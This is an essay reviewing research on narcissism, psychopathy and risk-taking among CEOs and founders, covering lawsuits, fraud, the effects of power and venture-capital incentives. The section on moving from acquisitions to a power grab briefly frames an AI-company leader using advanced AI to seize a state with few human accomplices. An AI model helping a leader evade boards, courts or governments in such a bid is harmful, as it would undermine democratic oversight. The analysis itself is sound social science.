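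Other studies have found similar results with simpler measures. In *Narcissistic CEOs and their earnings management*, Kontesa, Brahmana and Tong linked narcissism to earnings management at 514 listed companies in Malaysia. They suggest that shareholders should treat the number of photographs of the chief executive in the annual report as a warning sign. In *The Impact of CEO Narcissism on Earnings Management*, Capalbo, Frino and colleagues measured narcissism by how often chief executives used first-person pronouns when answering analysts' questions, and also found a positive link.

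*When Narcissism is a CEO's Kryptonite*, from Smith School of Business, summarises a study in which Jiang and colleagues used a similar pronoun measure to study chief executives' trades in their own companies' shares. They looked at every trade, legal or not, that didn't follow a regular yearly pattern. High scorers traded an extra 5.4 percentage points of their companies' stock in this way, and their trades were less profitable. But Carey and colleagues found that pronoun use has essentially no correlation with narcissism, so these two studies may have measured some other characteristic.

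O'Reilly and colleagues studied lawsuits at 32 large American technology companies, most of them in the Fortune 1000. They asked employees who had attended one of three business schools to rate how well eight words, including "arrogant", "boastful" and "temperamental", described their chief executive. They received 250 ratings, about eight per company. They then counted the lawsuits in each company's 2011 annual report.

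The correlation between narcissism and the number of lawsuits was 0.54, which is very high for a personality trait. With only 32 companies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.75. Part of the correlation reflects company size, since larger companies had chief executives who were more narcissistic and also had more lawsuits. After allowing for size, type of business and the chief executive's time in the job, each extra point on the seven-point narcissism scale went with about 1.6 times as many lawsuits. Lawsuits also lasted roughly five to seven months longer for each extra point, compared with an average length of about 20 months.

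American companies have to disclose all significant pending lawsuits, so this count doesn't depend on a regulator's choices. But it includes weak claims against companies that did nothing wrong and leaves out misconduct that nobody sued over. The employees who rated the CEOs may also have thought worse of them if they knew their company was in court.

Founders faced no more lawsuits than other chief executives. Stronger governance, such as an independent chair, made no significant difference either, but a sample of 32 companies is probably too small to detect such an effect. Buyl and colleagues found that knowledgeable outside directors did restrain risk-taking at banks.

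### Narcissism or overconfidence?

Economists have separately studied overconfident chief executives, who also take bold risks. In *CEO overconfidence and corporate investment* (2005), Malmendier and Tate looked at chief executives who kept their personal wealth tied up in their own company when they could have reduced their exposure, presumably because they expected the company to do very well. O'Reilly and colleagues report that overconfident chief executives overestimate the returns they can generate and make 65% more mergers than others.

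The findings on overconfidence are so similar to those on narcissism that researchers sometimes confuse the two traits. For instance, O'Reilly and colleagues say that narcissistic chief executives respond less to corrective feedback, but they cite a study of overconfident ones. They treat overconfidence as one of the main markers of narcissism, so a narcissism score may predict acquisitions largely because narcissists tend to be overconfident. To test this, researchers would have to measure both traits in the same people and check whether narcissism still predicted acquisitions among those who were equally confident.

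Studies of overconfident and narcissistic chief executives do differ in their results for company performance. Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, pooled earlier studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better, partly because they were more entrepreneurial. If narcissists took risks only because they were overconfident, their companies should do better too, but the evidence for that is mixed. Narcissism may therefore harm companies in other ways, such as through deals made for publicity. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups of studies use different measures, and good results can also make a chief executive more confident.

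Experiments cited by both Buchholz et al. and O'Reilly et al. suggest that narcissists see risks about as clearly as other people do but are more attracted to the possible rewards.

O'Reilly and colleagues tested how narcissists respond to a stated risk. In one experiment, 104 online participants with full-time jobs played a chief executive deciding whether to launch a product. Their lawyers put the chance of a lawsuit at either 20% or 80%. In another experiment, participants decided whether to settle a lawsuit that the company had a 20% or 80% chance of losing. Participants who took the riskier option could lose their own payment, which was only about $2.

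In experiments, more narcissistic participants were more willing to approve actions that might lead to a lawsuit. When deciding whether to settle, they paid less attention to the odds and were more sceptical of expert advice. A better forecast, the simplest remedy for overconfidence, is therefore less likely to work on them. But distrust of experts could be a form of overconfidence, so the experiments don't fully separate narcissism from overconfidence.

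### Did the chief executive cause the risk, or did the board choose it?

Even if researchers could measure narcissism perfectly, they would not know from that alone why narcissists run riskier companies. Suppose a software company's board decides to double the company's size by buying competitors, and hires a chief executive because she is bold and self-assured. She makes the acquisitions. Her narcissism would then correlate with them even if any other competent chief executive would have carried out the same plan.

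If researchers score a chief executive's narcissism early in the job and look at acquisitions years later, they can be fairly sure that the acquisitions didn't produce the score. But the board may have wanted acquisitions from the start and chosen the executive to make them. Controlling for company size or past performance helps only if those figures reflect what the board wanted, and boards rarely publish their reasons for choosing someone.

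O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They doubt that companies with many lawsuits tend to hire narcissists, partly because the average chief executive had been in the job for 7.8 years, while the average lawsuit had lasted less than two. Newer chief executives were also no more narcissistic than others and had no more lawsuits. This is decent evidence that most chief executives hadn't inherited their lawsuits, but companies in aggressive, lawsuit-prone businesses may still prefer aggressive leaders.

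The bank study has the advantage of a sudden shock. Few boards can have chosen a chief executive with the collapse of September 2008 in mind, so the boards of the narcissists' banks probably didn't plan the slow recovery. The risks the banks took before the collapse are harder to interpret. A board that wanted fast growth might hire a narcissist, give him stock options and approve of mortgage-backed securities, all for the same reason. That would produce the pattern Buyl and colleagues found, even if the chief executive's personality had little effect.

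Tuggle and colleagues' transcripts are similarly ambiguous. The chief executive may have talked the directors into taking risks, or the directors may have already liked risk and hired someone who agreed with them. A record of how the same directors discussed risk under the previous chief executive would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if he left because he died or fell ill and not because the board wanted to change course.

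Only experiments can rule out the board's choice as an explanation. The lawsuit experiments randomly assigned participants to face odds of 20% or 80%, so the participants' circumstances can't explain why narcissists reacted less to the difference. But researchers can't assign narcissism at random, so narcissistic participants may have differed from the others in other ways.

In an experiment that Savchuk describes, O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman found that people who imagined working for a more narcissistic chief executive made recommendations that put less weight on collaboration and integrity. The same team also surveyed nearly 900 business school alumni at 56 large technology companies and found less collaboration and integrity under more narcissistic chief executives. Together, these results make it more plausible that such leaders change how their subordinates behave. But the experiment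 involved an imaginary job, and in the survey the same alumni judged both the chief executive and the culture, so someone who disliked the boss may have marked down both.

Why narcissistic CEOs take risks matters for predicting what the leader of an AI company would do. If they take risks because of their personality, they might keep doing so when nobody has asked them to. If boards choose them to carry out bold plans, the same correlations are much weaker evidence of what they would do on their own initiative, such as trying to seize a state, which no board would have hired them to do.

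### From acquisitions to a power grab

Most of the conduct in these studies is legal and common. A large acquisition, for example, usually has the board's approval and the help of banks and law firms. If it fails, shareholders lose money and the CEO may lose their job. A CEO who would take that risk would not necessarily take one that could lead to prison.

Accounting fraud is a closer comparison, since it is illegal and shows a willingness to deceive people for personal advantage. But it can start with one optimistic estimate at the end of a bad quarter, which the chief executive expects to correct later. A few people in the finance department can carry it out, and the chief executive is often trying to keep a position they already have. Taking over a government would normally require many more people to cooperate, and some of them would have to understand what they were helping to do. Advanced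 AI might reduce that need, which is one reason to ask whether AI company leaders would attempt a power grab.

The motives may also differ. A narcissistic chief executive who makes a spectacular acquisition can expect attention from investors and the press. An illegal bid for power could bring him far more attention, but he could also lose the respect of the people he most wants to impress. Research on acquisitions, which are common, is a poor guide to such a rare decision, and it can't show whether he would care more about the attention or the respect.

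The chief executives in these studies also worked under boards, regulators and courts that could stop or punish them. At the banks, knowledgeable outside directors reduced the effect of narcissism on risk. An executive with AI systems powerful enough to overthrow a government might be able to ignore all of these restraints, and none of the studies observed such an executive.

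## Are CEOs and founders different from other people, and did they start out that way?

Studies of acquisitions, fraud and lawsuits mostly compare chief executives with one another, so they can't show whether chief executives as a group are unusual. Many people assume that reaching the top of a company takes some vanity or ruthlessness. If chief executives do have more of these traits than other people, companies may promote people who already had them (a selection effect), or power may bring them out in people who were once fairly ordinary.

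### How common is narcissism among chief executives?

The most useful figures come from the Stanford survey of company directors by David Larcker, Charles O'Reilly, Brian Tayan and Anastasia Zakolyukina. In the summer of 2020, 182 directors rated 179 chief executives of public and private companies on a shortened Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), from 1 (low narcissism) to 7 (high). According to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog, the directors had known these executives for 6.1 years on average, and nearly two thirds said they knew them very or extremely well.

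Tayan reports that the typical chief executive scored only 2.1. But 18% scored above 4, the researchers' cut-off for moderate to high narcissism. They compared this with an estimate by "some experts" that 5% of Americans are narcissistic, and concluded that narcissism might be up to three times as common among chief executives.

This comparison uses different measures for chief executives and the general public. The researchers didn't ask people who know ordinary Americans to fill in the same questionnaire, so it is unclear how many ordinary Americans would score above 4. If 15% did, chief executives would hardly stand out. The figure also depends heavily on the definition.

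| Who judged the chief executives | What counted as narcissistic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | A score above 4 on the shortened NPI | 18% |
| Directors | A score above 5 | 9% |
| Directors | A score above 6 | 2% |
| Directors | High extraversion and low agreeableness | 8% |
| Heads of human resources | "Clearly" narcissistic on a ten-item scale | 5% |

The 8% figure uses the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Grandiose narcissists tend to be outgoing and disagreeable. The last row comes from a 2016 survey of 126 heads of human resources, which Patrick Wright of the University of South Carolina describes in HR Magazine. Respondents rated 60% of their chief executives as high in humility. They see the chief executive more often than directors do, but they may hesitate to call their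 own boss a narcissist.

The Stanford survey also found that companies whose chief executives scored above 3.5 had a median share return of 4% a year, compared with 27% for the others. That difference is too large to be mainly due to personality. The directors knew how the shares had done when they filled in the questionnaire, which may have affected their ratings.

More surprisingly, narcissistic chief executives were more likely to run companies where shareholders elect the whole board every year and can change the bylaws by simple majority. Tayan suggests that a chief executive who already controls the directors may not need formal protection from shareholders. The exception was that narcissists were slightly more likely to lead companies with unequal voting rights, which can let a founder outvote everyone else.

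One survey result casts doubt on the Narcissism Index, which uses a large gap between the chief executive's pay and the deputy's as a sign of narcissism. Narcissistic chief executives in the survey earned more, but so did their deputies. The narcissistic chief executives earned 2.1 times as much as their deputies, compared with 2.3 times for the less narcissistic ones.

Newer research still uses such measures. *Ren narcissism*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, describes a 2026 study in which the psychologist Adam Grant and two colleagues scored the narcissism of 259 Fortune 500 chief executives from their signatures, portraits and relative pay. Those with the highest scores were more likely to chair their own boards. But chairing the board could itself have raised their scores, because a chief executive who is also the chair has a second job to be paid for and more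 reason to appear in the annual report.

### Where the claims about psychopaths come from

The claim that one in five CEOs is a psychopath goes back to September 2016, when Nathan Brooks, a doctoral student at Bond University, presented his research at a psychology congress in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society described his participants as 261 corporate professionals, and The Independent reported that they came from a study of supply chain management. Most people who work in supply chains don't run companies, so the figure is very weak evidence about CEOs.

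The figure of one in five is also suspiciously high, because it would make psychopathy more common in supply chain management than among male offenders, about 15% of whom reach the usual research threshold. Brooks probably used a looser definition.

In June 2017, a journal retracted a paper on the same topic by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon. According to Retraction Watch (2018), Fritzon said that she had paraphrased another student's dissertation, thinking it was Brooks's, and that Brooks had done nothing wrong. By her account, the problem was copied text in a literature review, so the retraction doesn't show that the data were wrong.

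*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) is a better study. Babiak, a consultant to seven US companies, assessed 203 managers and professionals whom the companies had chosen for management training. He used the Psychopathy Checklist, on which a rater studies someone's records, interviews them and scores them 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, such as lack of remorse. Researchers usually count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy.

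Eight of the 203 people, or 3.9%, scored at least 30. To compare them with the public, Babiak and his colleagues converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist. On that version, 3% of the managers reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2% of a community sample. That is fifteen times the community rate, but it amounts to only about six managers. Babiak was the only rater, and the companies that gave him access knew he was interested in problem employees. The managers' average score was slightly lower than the community sample's (2.17 against 2.67), so any excess was confined to a few individuals.

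Only 21 of the 203 were chief executives, presidents or division presidents. The correlation between psychopathy and rank was just 0.02, although The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported that the study's high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The nine highest scorers included two vice-presidents and two directors, and Babiak and colleagues mention no chief executive among them.

The study also found that people high in psychopathy tended to make a good impression but do poor work. Psychopathy correlated at 0.33 with colleagues' ratings of communication skills and at 0.30 with their ratings of strategic thinking. But it correlated at −0.41 with formal performance appraisals and at −0.71 with being a team player. The last correlation is far larger than is usual in personality research, perhaps because Babiak had talked to people's bosses, peers and subordinates before he scored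 them.

### Becoming a leader and leading well

Promotion often depends on impressions, so a trait could help someone become a leader without making them good at leading. Two meta-analyses test this by separating leadership emergence (whether other people see someone as a leader) from leadership effectiveness.

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples on psychopathy. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective once they led. The link with emergence held for men but was close to zero for women. Credé's university, Iowa State (2018), used the findings to rebut the "one in five" headlines, and Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite. But in a summary for SPSP, a society of personality psychologists, Landay and Harms warn that organisations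 fail to screen out dangerous men.

Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, did the same for narcissism. Narcissism correlated at 0.16 with emerging as a leader and at 0.03, practically zero, with leading well. Narcissistic leaders tended to rate themselves as more effective, with a correlation of 0.29. The correlation with emergence was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer. That fits the idea that narcissists' charm wears off, although the two estimates are too uncertain for us to be sure they differ.

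Extraversion explains the link between narcissism and emerging as a leader. It correlates at 0.55 with narcissism and at 0.33 with emergence. If narcissists became leaders only because they are outgoing, narcissism should correlate with emergence at the product of these, about 0.18. The actual figure is 0.16, so narcissism gives no further advantage once extraversion is held constant. The entitled part of narcissism apparently neither helps people rise nor holds them back, and it accompanies the outgoing part.

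A correlation of 0.16 can still make narcissists noticeably more common among chief executives, because so few people become one. Suppose that narcissism and the tendency to become a leader both follow a bell curve, and that only the 1% of people with the strongest tendency become chief executives. The most narcissistic 5% of people would then make up about 11% of chief executives, more than twice their share of the population. If only one person in a thousand became a chief executive, they would make up about 13%. So a weak correlation is consistent with the Stanford survey's suggestion that narcissists are overrepresented.

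The calculation assumes that 0.16 applies to a whole career. Twelve of the 18 samples behind it were undergraduates, and many of the studies measured leadership by asking people who had seemed like a leader in a group discussion. Impressing strangers for an hour is only a small part of what it takes to become a chief executive.

These findings only modestly support the argument in *What is malevolence?* that we should expect people in power to be substantially more likely than others to behave malevolently, partly because dark traits help people gain and keep power. The essay also argues that a few leaders would be dangerous even if leaders as a group were only as malevolent as everyone else, since it estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect 2% or more of the general population.

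### What founders are like

Founders don't need anyone to promote them, so they could differ from hired chief executives. The largest study of their personalities, *The Science of Startups* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023), used software to estimate 30 narrow traits from people's Twitter accounts, and compared about 4,400 founders with 6,000 employees. A second program, given only the estimated traits, correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees.

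The biggest difference was in adventurousness, a liking for variety and for starting new things. Founders were also less modest and more active. Of these traits, low modesty is the closest to narcissism, but it belongs to the admiration-seeking side of narcissism, which Horsten and colleagues found to be a weak sign of readiness to harm others.

The study's design probably exaggerates how different founders are. McCarthy and colleagues compared them with employees from the 112 occupations with the fewest founders, including cashier, bacteriologist and furniture remover. Senior managers would have been a stricter comparison group. Founders also use Twitter to promote their companies, so they may sound adventurous and immodest because that is good for business. All of these founders had raised at least $100,000 from venture capitalists, so their profile may partly reflect whom investors like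 to fund.

McCarthy and colleagues found six groups of founders rather than a single founder personality. They relate these groups to three startup stereotypes: the hacker who builds the product, the hustler who sells it and the hipster who designs it. Companies whose founders included all three were twice as likely to succeed, meaning they went public, bought another company or were acquired.

In an earlier paper, *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Entrepreneurial Status*, Zhao and Seibert (2006) pooled studies comparing entrepreneurs with managers. They found that entrepreneurs were more conscientious, more open to experience, more emotionally stable and somewhat less agreeable. The two groups did not clearly differ in extraversion, the trait that best predicts who becomes a leader inside an organisation.

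Dark traits may affect who wants to start a company. *The Dark Triad and Nascent Entrepreneurship* (Hmieleski and Lerner, 2016) found that business students high in narcissism had stronger intentions to become entrepreneurs. But many students who intend to start a company never do, and narcissistic students may just find it easier to picture themselves as founders.

The best evidence that founders were different from the start comes from *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2017). It uses an American survey that began following people in their teens and early twenties, and counts those who later ran their own incorporated business as entrepreneurs. As teenagers, the future entrepreneurs scored higher on aptitude tests, had higher self-esteem, and admitted to more illicit activities, such as shoplifting or using drugs. People who combined high ability with rule-breaking were especially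 likely to become entrepreneurs.

Running a company can't have caused someone to shoplift at 16, so this difference must have existed before they started one. But most incorporated businesses are small, and their owners include dentists and builders as well as technology founders. Teenagers who shoplift may also become law-abiding adults.

Some evidence suggests that founder-led companies have more misconduct. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and Arizona State University, whose work Dagens PS also describes, followed 504 listed companies for 13 years and found about twice as many irregularities, ranging from fraud to mistreatment of staff, in those led by their founders. The gap was much smaller when the founder had a strong second-in-command who could challenge his decisions. That is hard to explain by the founder's character alone, unless better-behaved founders are more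 likely to hire strong deputies. O'Reilly and colleagues found no such difference in lawsuits, but they had only 32 companies.

### Does power change people?

In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed a psychological version of the old idea that power corrupts. In their account, power makes people notice rewards more and threats less, so they act on impulses they would otherwise restrain and pay less attention to how their actions affect others.

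Psychologists have usually tested this by asking some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. In one experiment in *From Power to Action* (2003), Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee then seated each participant near a fan that blew annoyingly at them. People who had recalled having power were more likely to move the fan or turn it off.

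Some well-known results of this kind have not replicated. Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who recalled having power became worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view, but Ebersole and colleagues (2016) did not find the effect when they repeated one of the experiments with a much larger group for *Many Labs 3*. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (2010) claimed that standing in an expansive pose for a few minutes raised people's testosterone and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried this with 200 people and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but had no effect on their testosterone or risk-taking.

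Even if this effect were reliable, it would be weak evidence about chief executives, because spending five minutes remembering a summer job as a shift supervisor is very different from being obeyed by thousands of employees for years.

Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, compared the effects of power with those of a dominant personality. Across five studies with 1,366 people, they studied cheating on tasks that rewarded it, excuses for immoral conduct and breaches of Covid-19 rules. Dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did, and different kinds of power had inconsistent effects. Dominant people were also overrepresented in powerful jobs. Kim and Guinote suggest that power and dishonesty may go together because dominant people, who tend to be more dishonest, select themselves into powerful positions, rather than because power makes people dishonest.

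A survey at one point in time can't rule out that years in a powerful job make people more dominant. To rule that out, researchers have to measure personality before the career begins. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) did this in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*. They had personality questionnaires that students at American universities completed between 1999 and 2008, and in 2018 they asked the same people about their power at work. One study had 457 participants and a second had 214.

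Extraverted students had more power about 14 years later, with an effect of roughly 0.25 in both studies. Disagreeable students had about as much power as other students (effects of 0.05 and 0.02). This was true for men and women, and in both combative and friendly workplaces.

Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous, which hurt their chances about as much. Someone who could intimidate rivals and still be generous to allies would get the advantage without the drawback. The average result for disagreeable people may therefore understate the risk from the few who can control when they are unpleasant.

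Anderson and colleagues measured personality again in 2018 and got the same results. This is evidence against personality change as well as selection, because if power at work made people more selfish and combative, the powerful participants should have been more disagreeable by then. However, the participants described their own personalities and may not have noticed or admitted that they had changed. Only about a third of the former students in the first study responded, and most participants presumably had ordinary careers, with bosses of their own.

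Wealth may affect people in a similar way to power. In a 2026 study described by Dagens PS, psychologists at the University of Arizona and Arizona State University followed 915 people for a year. Richer participants met fewer hardships, helped others less and ended up feeling less empathy. The psychologists think that people in difficulty need help from others and give help in return, which builds empathy over time. If they are right, a founder who became rich at 25 would have had much less practice at exchanging help than most people. But the study lasted only a year, and the researchers could not control who was rich, so something other than wealth may explain the differences.

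A leader's behavior can also change because the people around him start to behave differently. Manfred Kets de Vries, who studies leadership at INSEAD, told an audience in Berlin that new senior managers are immediately surrounded by liars, because employees are afraid to tell them the truth. A chief executive might then make increasingly reckless decisions even though his personality has not changed, because nobody tells him when he is wrong.

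Workplaces can also bring out traits that people already have. *How do Dark Triad traits predict workplace deviance?* examined power distance, the extent to which people in an organisation accept that bosses stand far above their subordinates. Employees who were more narcissistic bullied more than others where power distance was high, but less than others where it was very low.

Something similar may happen in corporate scandals. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied the Psychopathy Checklist to six chief executives linked to major scandals, including those at Enron and WorldCom. Courts convicted all of them except Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers. The researchers concluded that weak ethical rules at a company can encourage a chief executive to act on dark tendencies, and that this conduct then weakens the rules further. The study had no comparison group of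 chief executives without scandals, and the researchers knew how each case had ended, which may have raised the scores.

### Telling selection from change

Powerful people could behave worse than others for three reasons. They may have been different beforehand, power may change their personalities, or power may remove the restraints on traits they already had. All three explanations would produce the same survey results among sitting chief executives, but they predict different patterns over a career.

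| Explanation | Before gaining power | In power | After losing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already scores higher and behaves worse than peers | Little change | Little change |
| Change | Similar to peers | Scores rise and conduct worsens | Scores may stay high |
| Removal of restraints | Scores higher but behaves normally | Scores stay the same and conduct worsens | Conduct improves |

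To tell whether the job changes people or selects those who already differ, researchers would need to follow people who nearly became chief executives as well as those who did. Suppose colleagues rate how entitled a board's two finalists are before the decision and again five years later. If only the winner has become more entitled, the job is the likely cause. If both finalists were already more entitled than other managers at the start, that points to selection. The ratings would have to come from people who don't depend on the winner's favour. Researchers would also need hundreds of such pairs, because any one winner might have changed after a divorce or an illness.

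None of these studies followed chief executives in this way. The closest evidence is Chatterjee and Hambrick's finding that executives who moved between companies kept similar scores on the Narcissism Index. That suggests their self-presentation was fairly stable, but all of them already held power when the scoring began.

The answer affects how to judge a leader who is about to gain far more power than any chief executive has had. If selection explains most of the difference, the leader's past conduct is a reasonable guide, and a board could learn a lot by talking to former colleagues. If power changes people, a good record is less reassuring, because the leader earned it before having that much power. Limits on the leader's power and tenure would then protect a company more than careful hiring would.

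The effect of removing restraints is harder to detect, because a leader who has always answered to investors, courts and key employees could behave well for decades without revealing how he would act once he no longer had to answer to them. His earlier career might still give some warning. Most founders have gone from managing a few people to managing thousands, and former colleagues could say whether he became harder to contradict as he needed them less.

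## Does venture capital select for grandiose and risk-loving founders?

Founders who want to build a large technology company usually need money from venture capitalists, whose funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit when the startup is acquired or goes public. Broughman and Wansley (2023) report in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that venture-backed startups are fewer than one in 400 new businesses but accounted for 47% of the companies that went public between 1995 and 2018. If investors favour a certain kind of founder, that kind will probably end up running many of the largest technology companies.

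Grandiose or risk-loving founders could become more common in two ways. Investors might prefer to fund them, or they might take such large risks that they are overrepresented among the few founders who succeed spectacularly.

### A few investments earn most of the money

Venture funds have power-law returns, so a few investments produce most of the gains. The investment firm Correlation Ventures examined more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than investors had put in, and only 4% returned more than ten times as much, according to the venture capitalist Seth Levine (2020) in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*. These returns are more skewed than investors often expect. Under a common rule of thumb, which Levine (2014) describes in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, they lose their money on a third of their investments, roughly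 break even on another third and make most of their profit on the rest. Correlation Ventures later found much the same pattern in newer data, as Levine (2019) reports in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*.

Broughman and Wansley cite data from a large investor in venture funds showing that about 6% of investments generated about 60% of returns. Andreessen Horowitz's *performance data and the babe ruth effect in venture capital* reports that, among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was about 20 times cost in good funds and almost 70 times in great funds. The best funds also had more investments that lost money. Outcomes are even more concentrated at Y Combinator, which funds very young startups. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 0.5% of Y Combinator companies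 account for more than two thirds of the total market value of all its companies.

A fund that backs 20 startups can lose everything on 19 of them and still triple its money if the last one returns 60 times its cost. In a fund with 100 equal investments, 65 of which lose everything, turning one failure into an investment that returns 20 times its cost would add 20% of the fund's capital to its returns. Reducing failures by 10%, so that six or seven of them broke even instead, would add about 6.5%. CFA Institute, an association for investment professionals, argues that a reduction of that size would meaningfully raise a portfolio's returns.

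Venture capitalists' pay also encourages them to take risks. They typically receive 20% of a fund's profits but don't have to cover any of its losses.

### The fund wants to continue and the founder wants to sell

Suppose a fund and a founder each own 20% of a startup, and another company offers to buy it for $60 million. If they refuse, the startup has a 2% chance of becoming worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The fund would get $12 million from the sale, while refusing would give it a 2% chance of $1 billion, worth $20 million on average. It owns shares in many other startups and can afford to lose this one, so it prefers to refuse the offer.

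The founder would also get $12 million from the sale, but she has only one startup. Suppose she has $1 million of other wealth and logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics under which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. If she refuses the offer, she has a 2% chance of ending up with $1.001 billion and a 98% chance of keeping her $1 million. Her expected utility from this gamble is the same as from having about $1.15 million for certain. The gamble is therefore worth only about $150,000 to her, so she should take the $12 million.

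The fund should continue whenever the chance of success is above 1.2%, but the founder should do so only if it is above 37%.

Real investors and shareholders do clash over such decisions. Broughman and Wansley describe a lawsuit in which ordinary shareholders of Good Technology claimed that the venture capitalists on its board had turned down a stock market listing because it would not have earned them enough, and had held out for a better deal that never came. Investors sometimes have a contractual right to veto a sale below a certain price. But a founder they force to continue may not work very hard, so they prefer one who wants to continue.

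Investors can look for founders who would want to continue anyway, whatever their reason. A founder who hardly minds risk would take the gamble knowing its true odds. An overconfident founder might refuse the offer because she overestimates her chance of success, putting it at 40%, even if she dislikes risk as much as anyone. A third might know the true odds and dislike the risk, but want very badly to be famous or to stay in charge. Only this last motive is close to grandiose narcissism, though someone could also want to stay in charge because she enjoys the work.

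The alternative is to offer an ordinary founder a better deal.

### How investors can persuade an ordinary founder

Broughman and Wansley think venture capitalists usually want more risk than founders do. They think the traditional view, in which investors supervise founders who might otherwise waste money or avoid hard work, gets this backward. In their model, investors and founders strike an unwritten bargain in which the founder pursues a risky strategy and the investors make that safer and more pleasant for her.

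As part of the bargain, investors usually buy shares with a liquidation preference, which entitles them to get their money back before the founder receives anything. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a startup raises $20 million in two stages. Each stage has a 50% chance of going well, and the founder chooses between a cautious strategy and a risky one.

| First stage | Second stage | Cautious strategy: company's value | Left after investors take back $20M | Risky strategy: company's value | Left after investors take back $20M |
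|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | Badly | $12M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Badly | Well | $25M | $5M | $50M | $30M |
| Well | Badly | $20M | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Well | Well | $75M | $55M | $150M | $130M |

If there were no preference, a risk-averse founder would choose the cautious strategy because it protects the founder when things go badly. The preference gives that protection to the investors instead. The risky strategy then leaves at least as much to share in every row, so even a very risk-averse founder has a financial reason to choose it.

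This makes her choose the risky strategy but doesn't compensate her for the risk. Her payout averages $30 million, but she would give up $17.25 million of that for a guaranteed payout. If investors let her sell $2 million of her shares when the first stage goes well, her average payout stays the same, but the amount she would give up falls to $14.79 million. The early cash helps because it leaves her with money in one of the cases where she would otherwise get nothing.

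Investors can also promise to let a founder keep her job when the company struggles, and to find her a soft landing if it fails, such as a position at a company that hires the whole team. These promises are hard to write into a contract, so investors need a reputation for being "founder-friendly". They earn it partly by giving up control. Founders Fund, the firm led by Peter Thiel, has announced that it does not replace founders.

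Founders seem to have gained power. Venture capitalists controlled 37.3% of startup boards after the first major funding round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within 40 months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced their founder with an outsider within four years.

These trends also have other explanations. Venture capitalists had more money to invest and may have competed for founders by supervising them less. Broughman and Wansley can't observe what investors tell founders in private, so they rely on investors' public advice, strategies that many startups share, and some accounts from founders. The founder of Zenefits, an insurance startup, recalled that he planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014 and that an investor on his board told him to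 aim for five times as many. If such advice is typical, some of the boldness of venture-backed companies comes from their investors and isn't evidence of the founder's personality.

### How much can early cash achieve?

Early cash makes much less difference to the founder with the $60 million offer. Suppose investors give her $10 million and let her keep her whole stake, which is more generous than a real sale of shares. With $11 million of other wealth, she would value the gamble at about $1 million, far less than the $12 million she would get by selling the company. One of Groupon's founders sold $300 million of shares before it went public, but even with that much cash she would value the gamble at only about $9 million. She would need roughly $600 million before she would rather continue than sell.

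Logarithmic utility is not the main reason for this. Broughman and Wansley set utility equal to the square root of wealth, which makes the founder less cautious. The gamble is then worth $1.6 million to her without early cash and $4.1 million with $10 million in early cash. The startup in their example is easier to accept because it has a 50% chance of leaving the founder with something, compared with 2% for hers.

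Liquidation preferences would help more. Say investors have put in $50 million, $10 million of it from this fund, and are entitled to take it back before anyone shares the rest. If the company sells for $60 million, the fund gets its $10 million back plus a fifth of the remaining $10 million, so it still receives $12 million. It still expects $20 million from continuing. But the founder now gets only $2 million from the sale. If she already has $10 million in early cash, the gamble of continuing is worth about $1 million to her, and enjoying her job might be enough to make up the difference.

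A real founder could also reconsider at each funding round, and perhaps sell some shares each time, which is less frightening than a single bet at 2%. So investors can get quite ordinary people to run very risky companies. Investors would still save money by finding founders who need less persuading, and Broughman and Wansley agree that venture capitalists prefer founders with a high tolerance for risk. They add that investors who funded only such founders would miss many promising companies, and that most startups have several founders, some of whom are likely to be cautious.

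### Who is left after the failures

Even if investors ignored personality, the most successful founders would tend to be people who had taken large risks. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 founders choose bold strategies. Their companies do as well on average as the others, but their results have 1.5 times the standard deviation. If each group's results follow a bell curve, we can calculate how many founders in each group would do extremely well. The table measures success in standard deviations of the other 9,000 founders' results.

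| Founders | Bold | Ordinary | Bold founders' share | Their share if boldness lowers average results by half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entrants | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 10% |
| More than 2 standard deviations above average | 91 | 205 | 31% | 19% |
| More than 3 standard deviations above average | 23 | 12 | 65% | 45% |

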